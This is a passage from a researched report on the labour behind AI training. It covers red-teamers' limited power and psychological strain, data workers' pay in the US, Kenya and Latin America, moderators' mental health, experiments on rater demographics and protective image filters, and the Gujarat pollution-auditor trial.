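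The study's main finding is that red-teamers had little power. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the "blue team", which defends the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Red-teaming usually started after engineers had built the software, and sometimes just before its release, when a serious problem was most expensive to fix.

The two outsourced red-teamers described pressure to let the blue team win. One said that by the fifth day of testing his boss had hinted that it should, to avoid trouble later. The other said of his managers, "They want the blue team to win." He had broken into a weather prediction system and paused the sensors that fed it, and his team had also made the system produce false disaster warnings. Managers at first thought the warnings might be useful for publicity, but later ordered the team to stop.

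These two interviews fit the theory that a tester who depends on a client will avoid unwelcome findings, but they cannot show that contractors are under more pressure than employees. An employee in the same study also described strong pressure after her virtual clothing and make-up app fell short of Apple's standards for release.

Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One outsourced red-teamer said managers might give some guidance in meetings, but staff had to look after their own mental health. Colleagues relied on each other, and some felt guilty for passing disturbing material on to people they liked.

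Ren and colleagues also report that managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Their evidence comes mainly from one of the two women they interviewed, who worked for an e-commerce company. When she joined, most of the red-teamers were men. The senior colleague who had introduced her to the team had already resigned, and he told her the material had affected his sex life. Other men who said the work made them uncomfortable left or moved to other tasks. Managers thought women were more "stable" and less likely to quit, and by the time of the interview women did all of this testing.

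Her account is detailed and plausible, and she was there while the change happened. But it covers one company, and the other woman in the study tested a fashion app. Even so, the reasoning she attributes to her managers is worrying. They noticed that the work was harming men and gave it to women without finding out whether it harmed women too. If the women complained less, it may have been because they had less power to refuse.

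### Acting the part of an attacker

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming may also cause a kind of distress that ordinary content moderation does not. The paper draws on existing research on other jobs and includes no new interviews. A moderator has to judge a racist post, while a red-teamer testing whether a chatbot will write one has to imagine what a white supremacist would ask, use the right coded language, and try to persuade the chatbot if it refuses. A successful attempt produces something vile, and the red-teamer then records how harmful it is and starts again.

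Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labour" and think it can change how red-teamers see themselves, because they have helped to make the material. One possible result is moral injury, the guilt and shame that people may feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deepest beliefs. Some red-teamers in earlier interviews and press reports described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts.

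Their evidence that taking part is worse than watching comes largely from war. American veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. This compares acting with witnessing well, but red-teamers, unlike these veterans, know they are dealing with software and not a real person.

To answer that objection, Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman when she made mistakes in a memory task. They knew she was not real but still showed physical signs of stress. The stress was weaker, though still above the baseline, when she communicated only by text, which is the condition closest to attacking a chatbot. Stress during an experiment is also weak evidence of whether someone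 will have nightmares a year later.

Anthropic, however, asked its red-teamers about their well-being and found that they felt positive about the tasks. According to Gillespie and colleagues, Anthropic had enlisted several hundred crowdworkers for its early red-teaming and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Many people may enjoy outwitting a machine, at least for a while. The overall result could also be positive even if a minority were badly affected.

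Researchers could test this directly by having one group write attacks and another read and label the resulting transcripts, then comparing the groups' sleep and distress over several months. If both groups suffered equally, the protections used for moderators, such as limits on exposure, might be enough. If the attack writers suffered more, they would also need help with guilt, and probably a real right to decline certain roles. Gillespie and colleagues point out that red-teamers employed by a company may not be able to refuse a request, even though their jobs are more secure than a contractor's.

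### Satisfied workers and the companies' replies

Some interviewees like their work. One of the in-house red-teamers in China found it "very meaningful", because he used an attacker's methods without stealing anything or breaking the law. One of the two outsourced red-teamers thought of using ChatGPT to rewrite a single piece of misinformation in many ways. His whole team adopted the method and eventually began to lead the exercises instead of the blue team.

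Satisfied data workers appear less often in these studies, partly because of how the researchers recruited. OpenAI's 2022 survey, in which most contractors called their pay fair, was biased towards satisfied workers. Pay is an obvious attraction for specialists, since Outlier has advertised work for biologists and programmers at $30 to $50 an hour. Others value being able to work from home or earn foreign currency where local jobs are scarce. Nacho Barros, who took up labelling in Valencia during the pandemic, told AFP that governments should recognise it as a job, like plumbing or carpentry.

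People can have good reason to take a job they would rather not do. Roukaya al-Hammada's inquiry among Syrian refugees in Lebanon is titled "If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks". Losing the work might leave such people worse off, which is a good argument against simply closing the industry down, but a much weaker one against explaining to workers how their tasks are graded or paying them on time.

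Scale AI told AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive content in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. These protections are useful, especially the warning for workers who know what they cannot bear to see. But the option to stop is worth less if workers lose the fee for an unfinished task or get fewer offers afterwards, because those who need the money most will be the least able to use it.

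Meta told Equidem that it requires its contractors to provide on-site support from trained practitioners around the clock, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms*. Equidem's interviewees described supervisors who threatened workers who took more than an hour and a half of well-being breaks a week. Aapti heard that in Indonesia such breaks either counted against a worker's productivity or had to be made up without pay. Both accounts could be true, because a company can pay for a counsellor whom workers are afraid to visit. Vendors could help settle this by publishing how many workers use the support and whether their targets are lowered when they do.

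Anthropic told AFP that its subcontractors must follow its wellness standards and pay labellers at least $16 an hour. OpenAI said it acts when a subcontractor breaks its rules. Google said that GlobalLogic, which supplied raters for its Gemini models, was responsible for the raters' working conditions as their employer, though Google also carries out audits.

OpenAI told Equidem that it had investigated the claims and found no evidence to support them. ByteDance did not reply. OpenAI's denial is hard to assess because Equidem had used pseudonyms to protect its interviewees, so OpenAI could not easily look up individual cases. Workers who feared retaliation also had good reason not to identify themselves to the client. An independent investigator could compare the two accounts if workers gave their names in confidence and the vendors opened their records of shifts, targets and complaints.

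## What surveys and clinical studies find about pay and health

Unlike interviews, a survey can show how common low pay and mental strain are, if the people who answer it resemble those who don't. A representative sample of data workers is hard to get because only the vendors have lists of them. This is less of a problem for one survey of moderators' health, because a company sent it to its whole moderation staff and four in five answered.

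### Data workers in the United States

The Alphabet Workers Union, which belongs to the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025. The most common employers were the vendors Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The resulting report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, gives a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. At those medians, a worker paid for all 52 weeks would earn $22,620 a year, which is above the 2025 federal poverty guideline for a single person ($15,650) but below the guideline for a family of three ($26,650).

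Part-time employees earned a median of $14.60 an hour, independent contractors $20.50 and full-time employees $21. Contractors are worse off than full-time employees on a similar rate, because they have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay. More than half of them also trained without pay, compared with a tenth of full-time employees.

Unpaid waiting lowers the real wage further. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and 30 percent said they were paid for this time. Someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours a week earns $435. Three unpaid hours reduce the real rate to $13.59 an hour, and eight reduce it to $11.76. Both rates are above the federal minimum of $7.25 but below the $13.75 that Missouri required at the time. Kirn Gill, who rates Google search results for Telus in Missouri, earned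 $14 an hour and expected to lose the job when the state minimum rose to $15.

Some pay rules also affect the quality of the work. A former Outlier worker described red-teaming tasks with a two-hour limit, in which anyone who failed to break the model in time earned nothing. This gives red-teamers a good reason to try familiar attacks and avoid difficult ones, so the developer may not learn about weaknesses that take longer to find.

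In TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, only 23 percent of respondents had health insurance from their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The survey probably overstates hardship, because the organisers recruited through social media and worker networks and told people in the introduction that the results would support worker organisations. The report also gives the share of contractors as 19 percent in one place and 23 percent in another. The survey is good evidence that a substantial group of Americans do this work for about $15 an hour, but $15 may not be the national median.

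Many respondents liked the work itself, especially being able to do it from home. A third reported a disability, and some said they could not manage an ordinary workplace. According to Combs, the Oxford Economics report for Scale AI found that many annotators saw the job as a stepping stone. Respondents to the union's survey more often complained that they saw no way to advance.

Specialists can earn much more per hour, but most of the published rates for them come from advertisements. Outlier's rate of $30 to $50 an hour for biologists and programmers does not show how many hours they get. The Star's figures for Mercor, $4 million a day among 30,000 contractors, average about $133 each per day, which is less than three hours' work at $50 an hour. A biologist who gets nine hours a week at that rate earns $450, barely more than the typical respondent in the union's survey. One respondent with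 a PhD said the company had recruited experts in particular areas of biology and then given them the same tasks as everyone else.

### Pay against the local cost of living

Fifteen dollars an hour would be excellent pay in Nairobi, so wages there should be compared with local living costs. The legal minimum wage is one local benchmark, but it may not cover a family's needs. A living wage is an estimate of the pay that would. *Living Wage for Lake Naivasha, Kenya* (Global Living Wage Coalition, 2025) estimates that a family of five needs KSh 56,762 a month to live decently. Such families have an average of 1.69 workers, so each worker must take home about KSh 33,600. Adding tax and other deductions brings the monthly living wage to KSh 40,655, or about $315. This estimate is for Kenyan towns outside the big cities, and Nairobi is probably more expensive.

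Sama raised its lowest Kenyan salary to KSh 30,805 in August 2025. The company says it follows the method that the economists Richard and Martha Anker developed for estimating living wages. Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin that scores employers out of ten, found that Sama had left out dependants when it calculated workers' food costs. Food is usually the largest expense in a poor household.

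A smaller survey suggests that many Kenyan data workers earn less than Sama's minimum. WageIndicator, which collects wage data, worked with the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, to survey 57 people for its report *Life After Meta* (2026).

| Workers in Kenya | Pay per month | Share of the Naivasha living wage |
|---|---|---|
| Sama, lowest salary | KSh 30,805 | 76% |
| Men in the 2026 survey, average | KSh 26,107 | 64% |
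| Women in the 2026 survey, average | KSh 21,850 | 54% |

The averages are not adjusted for hours and cover only each person's main platform or employer, so some people's total income was higher. After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94 percent of the women and 72 percent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned what it estimates a self-employed person needs, which includes the cost of internet and electricity. The women worked an average of 20 unpaid hours a month. The survey took place as Meta was ending its contract with Sama, and more than 1,000 workers lost their jobs as a result, so it may have drawn people who were unusually anxious about money.

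Sama's Fairwork score fell from five in 2023 to three in 2025, but the scoring method had changed, so the drop does not show that conditions got worse. In 2023 Fairwork gave points partly for promises, and Sama had made 24. In 2025 it counted only changes that had taken effect, and it could not confirm seven of the 24. Sama paid above the legal minimum and on time, and it had tied contracts to the length of projects. Workers said that meetings, corrections and even wellness sessions could fall outside paid hours, and Sama changed its overtime policy after Fairwork raised this. The researchers interviewed 32 workers. Sama had refused them access to its sites and permission for a company-wide survey, which could have shown whether those 32 were typical.

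Online platforms mostly did worse. *Cloudwork Ratings 2025* (Fairwork, 2025) scored 16 of them, using company documents, managers' evidence and a survey of 776 workers. ComeUp, Elharefa and Translated scored eight, Terawork and Creative Words seven, and Prolific five. Among platforms known for data work, Appen scored three, Remotasks two, Clickworker one, and Microworkers and Amazon Mechanical Turk zero. Only four of the 16 (ComeUp, Elharefa, Terawork and Translated) earned the point for paying most workers at least their local minimum wage, and none of those four is mainly a data-labelling platform.

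A missing point means only that Fairwork lacked the evidence to award it. Scale AI, which owns Remotasks, told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates, but pay could still fall below the minimum once waiting time is included. High scores also need caution, because terms of service can improve faster than earnings. Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, went from one to eight after making 14 changes to its terms. In the newest assessment, Fairwork (2026) found that Tinkogroup, an Estonian vendor whose workers are mostly in Ukraine, had made 15 changes but still paid less than living-wage estimates and offered no paid leave.

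The evidence from Latin America is much thinner. Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, surveyed 30 annotators and reports that 68.8 percent were women. That percentage matches 11 out of 16 people but no whole number out of 30, so it probably leaves out many of those surveyed. Half of those who answered a question about payment said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. Women most often named low pay and lack of benefits as their main difficulties, but Mushro, who is affiliated with the data company Sapien AI, gives no typical wage. She puts Venezuela's minimum wage at $2.40 an hour, which looks like the monthly figure. With a legal minimum that low, almost any payment in dollars would meet it, so only a living wage would be a useful comparison.

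### What OpenAI paid Sama

The best-known pay figures in the industry are several years old. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME on Kenyan workers who had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI. The contract set a fee of $12.50 an hour, according to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*. The lowest-paid labellers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers Earning Less than $2* (2023), and the highest-paid took home about $2. Labellers therefore received 11 to 16 percent of the fee.

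Sama told TIME that the $12.50 hourly fee also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. It said workers took home $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, or 12 to 30 percent of the fee, but would not say which jobs paid the higher amounts. Tax explains part of the gap, because the fee is before tax and the wages are after it. Mercor passes on about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, but they work from home and pay for their own equipment. Without Sama's accounts, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fee was profit.

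The pay was low by local standards but not extraordinary. TIME gave the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi as $1.52 an hour. The stronger criticism is that paying more would have cost very little. The contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, according to Business Today. That would buy 16,000 hours of work, so an extra $2 an hour for the labellers, enough to double the pay of those at the top of TIME's range, would have cost $32,000 before tax.

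OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that counselling was available, that workers could refuse assignments without penalty, and that suitably trained people would handle the sensitive material. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

### How many moderators are unwell

The best measurements of moderators' mental health come from a company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the company's roughly 200 moderators. They used the CORE-10, a questionnaire with ten questions about the past week, on topics such as anxiety, depression, trauma and risk of self-harm. Scores range from 0 to 40, and higher scores mean more distress.

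Twenty-four percent of the moderators had moderate to severe distress, compared with 17 percent in a study of British students. A third of the moderators scored 13 or more on the questionnaire, a level associated with clinical depression, though a questionnaire cannot diagnose it. Their average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 among 535 adults in an earlier study of the general population. The moderators were mostly young men in Asia, so differences in age, sex and country may explain part of these gaps.

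The high response rate limits the possible error in the 24 percent figure. The true figure would be about 20 percent if none of the moderators who didn't respond were distressed, and about 40 percent if all of them were. In an earlier anonymous online survey by Spence and colleagues, 35 percent of moderators had moderate to severe distress and 48 percent reached the level associated with depression. Those higher rates may reflect harsher jobs, or distressed moderators may have been more likely to take the survey.

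There is still no good estimate of how many moderators have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Spence and DeMarco measured secondary trauma, the effects of exposure to other people's suffering, on a scale that does not diagnose PTSD. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe one case at a Barcelona hospital of a moderator with PTSD. This shows that moderators can have the disorder, but a single case can't be used to estimate how common it is.

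The largest set of diagnoses comes from a lawsuit. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a Kenyan psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama. They were among 185 people suing Meta and Sama, 144 of whom had volunteered for an assessment. A psychiatrist's examination is better evidence about a particular person than a questionnaire, and 140 serious cases from one employer would be alarming whatever share of its moderators they represented.

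But claimants are not a random sample of moderators. People join a lawsuit because they believe the job harmed them, and those with worse symptoms have more reason to join and to be assessed. A diagnosis also helps their case, which can influence how even honest claimants describe their symptoms. Many had lost their jobs by the time Kanyanya saw them, and unemployment also causes distress. If the 140 came from a workforce of 1,000, the rate would be 14 percent if nobody else was ill, and far higher if many of their colleagues were ill but never sued.

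### Disturbing material or a bad job

Employers should limit how much distressing material moderators see, for example by blurring images, if that material causes most of the harm, but a secure job would help more if quotas and short contracts are the main cause. Spence and DeMarco provide the best evidence on exposure. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, after allowing for age, sex, location and time in the role. The daily group also had more symptoms of secondary trauma. The weekly or monthly group scored almost the same as people who saw such content less often, so most of the difference appears only with daily exposure.

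Of the 46 moderators who saw distressing content every day, 30 (65 percent) scored above the CORE-10's non-clinical range and 16 scored within it. Among the other 114 moderators, 39 (34 percent) scored above that range.

These figures do not prove that the content caused the distress. Moderators reported how often they saw content they found distressing, and people who are already unwell may find more content distressing. Daily exposure may also go with tighter targets or worse shifts, which the researchers did not include in their analysis. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed people for 18 months, which is better for seeing how symptoms develop, but they used a psychological support programme throughout.

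Other findings suggest that the job itself affects well-being. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support at the same company said their well-being had improved, even though the new work was more disturbing. Spence and DeMarco suggest that support designed for moderators may explain this. Nearly a third of all respondents had at least some concern about whether that support was confidential, and they had more distress and trauma symptoms than their colleagues. The concern may have made them feel worse, or people with more symptoms may have worried more about privacy. The study did not test the health effects of non-disclosure agreements, which impose a broader kind of secrecy.

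Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023, so its workers since then offer a rough comparison with moderators. Sama workers interviewed for Fairwork's 2025 report still described strain and fear. An image annotator on six-month contracts said her brain felt "locked in a tiny container" at the end of a shift. In WageIndicator's survey, six in ten Kenyan data workers called their work mentally exhausting, and the risk of exhaustion was higher among those with intense job insecurity. However, exhaustion is not the same as PTSD, and neither group is a proper control for moderators.

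On this evidence, frequent exposure is the best measured predictor of trauma symptoms, while job insecurity and long hours probably do more to cause exhaustion and worry. None of these studies measures both well enough to show which does more harm overall. A vendor already has records of what each moderator reviewed and on what terms, so it could find out by comparing moderators who review the same material on different contracts, and moderators who review different material with the same contracts and targets.

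Employment terms also affect whether people get treatment. Pendse and colleagues cite a contract moderator who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist because she lacked the insurance she needed. In the union's American survey, 62 percent of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support, and only 1 percent reported a time limit on sensitive work. Eleven percent said they would lose their job if they refused to sign a consent form for sensitive material.

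Apart from Anthropic's questions to its early red-teamers, researchers have hardly measured red-teamers' health. The American survey covered red-teamers but did not report their health separately. Nobody therefore knows how their health compares with moderators'. A vendor with a few hundred red-teamers could start by giving them the CORE-10, which takes a few minutes and would allow a direct comparison with Spence and DeMarco's moderators.

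## What experiments show about raters, exposure to harmful material and inspectors' pay

Surveys cannot easily show whether disturbing material causes moderators' distress. Experiments are better at answering questions of cause because researchers decide who gets which treatment. Researchers have tested filters that hide part of a disturbing image, and a system in the Indian state of Gujarat under which factories stopped choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. They have also trained chatbots on different groups' ratings to find out whether it matters who does the rating.

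### The same answers rated by different people

A comparison between groups of raters is fair only if they judge the same material. For PRISM, a collection of feedback from 2024, people held their own conversations with chatbots, so one group might give lower ratings because it had raised more difficult subjects. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes an earlier collection that avoids this problem by having many people rate each conversation for safety. The dataset records how the votes split by ethnicity, age and gender instead of reducing them to a single label.

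Suppose 50 men and 50 women rate a reply as safe or unsafe, and 45 of the men and 15 of the women call it safe. A developer that keeps only the majority's label, "safe", won't see that 70 percent of the women called the reply unsafe.

DICES can show that groups disagree, but not whether the disagreement changes a finished model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested this by training models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, scoring them from one to five on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a model without safety filters, so they contained plenty that raters could object to.

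Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives as 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did. The differences are smaller than these percentages suggest, because the percentages come from a type of regression that normally measures odds. If a woman has a 50 percent chance of rating an answer above a certain level of toxicity, a man's chance is about 45 percent.

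Women also disagreed a great deal among themselves, as did men. Agreement within each group was 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. So although the groups' average ratings differ, a rater's gender is a poor guide to how they will judge a particular answer.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and repeated this with seven different starting models. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes better-rated answers more likely without first training a reward model. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity, on a 100-point scale, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and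 Black participants' ratings was about the same.

The experiment is good evidence that changing the raters changes the model. It does not show that White or liberal raters are better at teaching a model to be considerate, or which group's model people would prefer to use. Another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring, and it agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time. If Black participants valued a kind of consideration that GPT-4o-mini does not recognise, a model trained on their ratings could learn it and score lower as a result. A simpler explanation is that Black participants gave the original answers higher marks, so their ratings may have given the training less to correct.

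Researchers also cannot randomly assign people's gender or political views. The regression controlled for age, country, ethnicity and politics, but the groups may also differ in education or income. All the prompts concerned gender, on which men and women are especially likely to disagree, so the gap might be much smaller for questions about tax or cooking.

### What the developer does with the ratings

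Some technical choices affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. The table shows the results of Ali and colleagues converted to the same 100-point scale.

| Choice | Options compared | Extra reduction in toxicity with the first option |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Women or men | 3.5 points |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 4.4 points |
| Disagreement | Average rating or majority vote | 7.1 points |
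| Disagreement | Every rating or majority vote | 8.4 points |
| Training method, with two goals at once | DPO or a rival method, GRPO | 13.9 points |

Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed was the worst way to handle disagreement. It reduced toxicity by 3.9 points compared with the untrained model, while keeping every rating reduced it by 24.2 points. Raters disagreed about 85 percent of the answers, so requiring agreement discarded most of them.

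Keeping every rating also gives the model more examples than a majority vote does, since about three people rated each answer. But averaging did nearly as well with only one rating per answer, probably because an average still reflects strong objections. If three people rate an answer's toxicity at 3, 3 and 5, the majority rating is 3, which is neutral. The average is 3.67, which rounds to 4, so the model learns that the answer is somewhat toxic.

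The result for rating scales is weaker than it looks. Everyone used the five-point scale, and the researchers later created the two-point version by merging its categories and dropping the neutral ratings. This shows what is lost by discarding detail that raters have already supplied, but people given only two options may think differently about the question from the start.

Developers and vendors make these choices, usually without the raters seeing how. A woman who marks an answer as highly toxic cannot know whether a majority vote will later discard her rating. A developer that recruits a balanced group of raters but keeps only the majority's view may lose much of the range of views it paid for.

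Pay and instructions may matter too, but these experiments do not isolate their effects. Ali and colleagues gave everyone the same definitions. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited many more people, 23,404 in Britain and the United States, to compare 28 models. It divided participants into 22 groups by location, age, ethnicity and politics, but offered them all £9 an hour, so it cannot show whether someone on £4 an hour would take less care.

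Instructions may be especially important because raters reward some features without being asked to. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people consistently preferred models that researchers had trained on human preferences. Those models also wrote 71 more characters in the first reply and 297 more over a whole conversation. Longer replies tended to get higher ratings, and the trained models' advantage shrank substantially once the researchers controlled for length. People also liked specific answers, and specificity is a better reason than length to prefer a reply. A vendor could test how much instructions matter by telling a random half of its raters to ignore length, then training one model on each half's ratings.

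### AI in place of human raters

Raters sometimes get help from AI, like the retail specialist who used two chatbots to find a prompt that both would fail on. If many raters use chatbots to compare answers, the differences between groups' ratings will probably shrink. A conservative and a liberal who ask the same chatbot which answer is better may submit the same opinion. Ali and colleagues cite a study in which 21 models showed much less variety in their preferences than 15,000 people in five countries. Attention checks, which Ali and colleagues used, catch people who click without reading, but a chatbot can pass many of them.

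A developer might instead ask an AI model to rate answers as if it belonged to a particular group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared such ratings with those of real people and found that describing a group to a model shifted all its ratings up or down, in a direction that did not reliably match the group's views. Many models' offensiveness ratings moved further from the human ones. Their politeness ratings mostly moved closer, but only because they had started too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people, so almost any upward shift would have helped.

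Further training does not reliably solve the problem. *Population Fidelity* (2026) measured how well models represented survey respondents in various countries, before and after researchers tuned the models towards Germany or Mexico. Tuning towards Germany improved the match with Germans in 18 of 48 comparisons (37.5 percent) and with people in other countries in 38 percent, so it helped no more often for Germans than for others. Tuning towards Mexico improved the match with Mexicans in 18 of 48 comparisons and with people in other countries in 32 percent.

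These results are compatible with the effects Ali and colleagues found. Women's ratings made a model less toxic on average, but the model may not reproduce women's judgments of toxicity, including their disagreements, so developers that want to know what a group thinks still have to ask its members.

### Blurred and greyscale images

Social media companies began offering moderators protective filters before there was much evidence that the filters worked. In 2019 Facebook announced controls that let moderators blur images and mute videos. The idea is that moderators can often recognise a beheading without seeing every detail.

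Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested image blurring on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person classified three sexual, three violent and three harmless images. Some people saw the originals, and others saw them with a fixed blur, either medium or strong. The remaining groups started with a strong blur that they could reduce with a slider or remove from small areas by clicking on them or moving the mouse over them. About 100 people tried each version.

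Fixed blurring lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with the medium blur and 27 points with the strong one, compared with viewing the originals. A moderator who reviews 700 cases in a shift would make about 80 more mistakes with the medium blur, too many to meet a 98 percent accuracy target.

The adjustable versions did much better. People who revealed parts of the image with the mouse were as accurate as those who saw the originals, and took about as long. Das and colleagues found that adjustable blurring could also reduce the emotional impact. People who adjusted the blur with a slider reported more positive feelings afterwards than people who saw the originals. Their accuracy was 4.5 points lower, which may have been due to chance in a study of this size. If the loss is real, it would be enough to make a moderator miss a 98 percent target.

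In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan describe how Google tested image filters on its own moderators during their normal work. The moderators reviewed unmodified images for two weeks, and then 76 of them switched to greyscale and 37 to blurred images for another two. They could restore the original when they needed to. Greyscale improved the positive feelings of the moderators who used it, and they still flagged the most violent images effectively. Blurring irritated the moderators who used it and worsened their mood. Neither filter changed how often moderators felt negative emotions such as fear or distress.

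The trial used real moderators, which makes it more realistic than one with online volunteers, but its design was weaker. The researchers compared each person's mood before and after the change, so a quieter fortnight or the hope that greyscale would help could explain some of the improvement. Both researchers worked for Google, which had an interest in finding a cheap remedy, although they did report that blurring had failed.

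Later simulations of moderation work have been less encouraging. People assigned to blurred or greyscale images became about as anxious as people who saw the originals, and had about as many intrusive memories in the minutes afterwards. Letting people choose the format did not help either. Seventy percent chose the originals, and half of those said they wanted to judge the images accurately. People who saw the blurred versions tried hard to imagine what was missing, which may be why blurring failed to protect them.

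The simulations used fixed filters, so they do not contradict the better results for a blur that people can adjust on each image. Someone who controls the blur can look briefly at the part of the image that decides the case and leave the rest hidden. The sense of control may also help in itself. A vendor that wants to use blurring should therefore make it adjustable and optional.

*Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) tested filters that blur part of an image and others that change its style. Partial blurring reduced negative feelings by an average of 26 percent, and 103 of 107 people could still interpret the image, mostly from the parts left clear. A filter that turned a photograph into a coloured drawing reduced negative feelings by 18 percent, but people had found the original only mildly disturbing. A painting filter made some people uneasy in a new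 way. These figures are not a fair ranking of the filters because the images differed in how disturbing they were.

Video is harder to moderate because it has movement and sound. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* compared six ways to protect people who review it and found that two significantly reduced negative emotions. One turned the video into a cartoon, and the other inserted pleasant videos between the disturbing ones. But looking at pictures of baby animals and landscapes during breaks did little to help more than 300 experienced moderators who judged a series of text posts. Those who had done the job longest had the strongest negative emotions.

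None of these experiments shows a lasting benefit. Most measured people's feelings immediately after a short task, and Google's trial lasted four weeks. None tested time limits either, which Spence and DeMarco's findings on daily exposure make worth trying. A vendor could test a limit fairly easily by randomly choosing which teams spend no more than two hours a day on the worst material and comparing everyone's symptoms after six months. It would have to keep pay and targets the same for all teams, or those with a limit might feel better or worse for other reasons.

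Visual filters are also useless for much of the work behind chatbots, because labellers who classify text have to read it and red-teamers have to write some of it too. To protect these workers, employers would have to reduce the amount of disturbing text each person handles or let people refuse it.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered certain polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. The factories chose and paid the auditors, much as AI developers now choose and often pay their assessors. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

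The scheme required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

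Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
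- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at factories under the old system and found that auditors were reporting many factories that exceeded the legal limit as just within it. This made the factories look legal without making them look suspiciously clean. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings.

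Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, to around 5 percent.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. The same firms were more honest under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms replacing dishonest ones. This is strong evidence that the old arrangement had caused much of the false reporting.

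The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution. Six months after the last audits, their average reading was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the trial's authors belong to, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

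The dirtiest factories made nearly all the improvement, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator ordered or threatened closure or disconnection in more than 70 percent of its responses to readings over ten times the legal limit, but in less than 10 percent of its responses to readings just over the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also made the measured reduction larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations.

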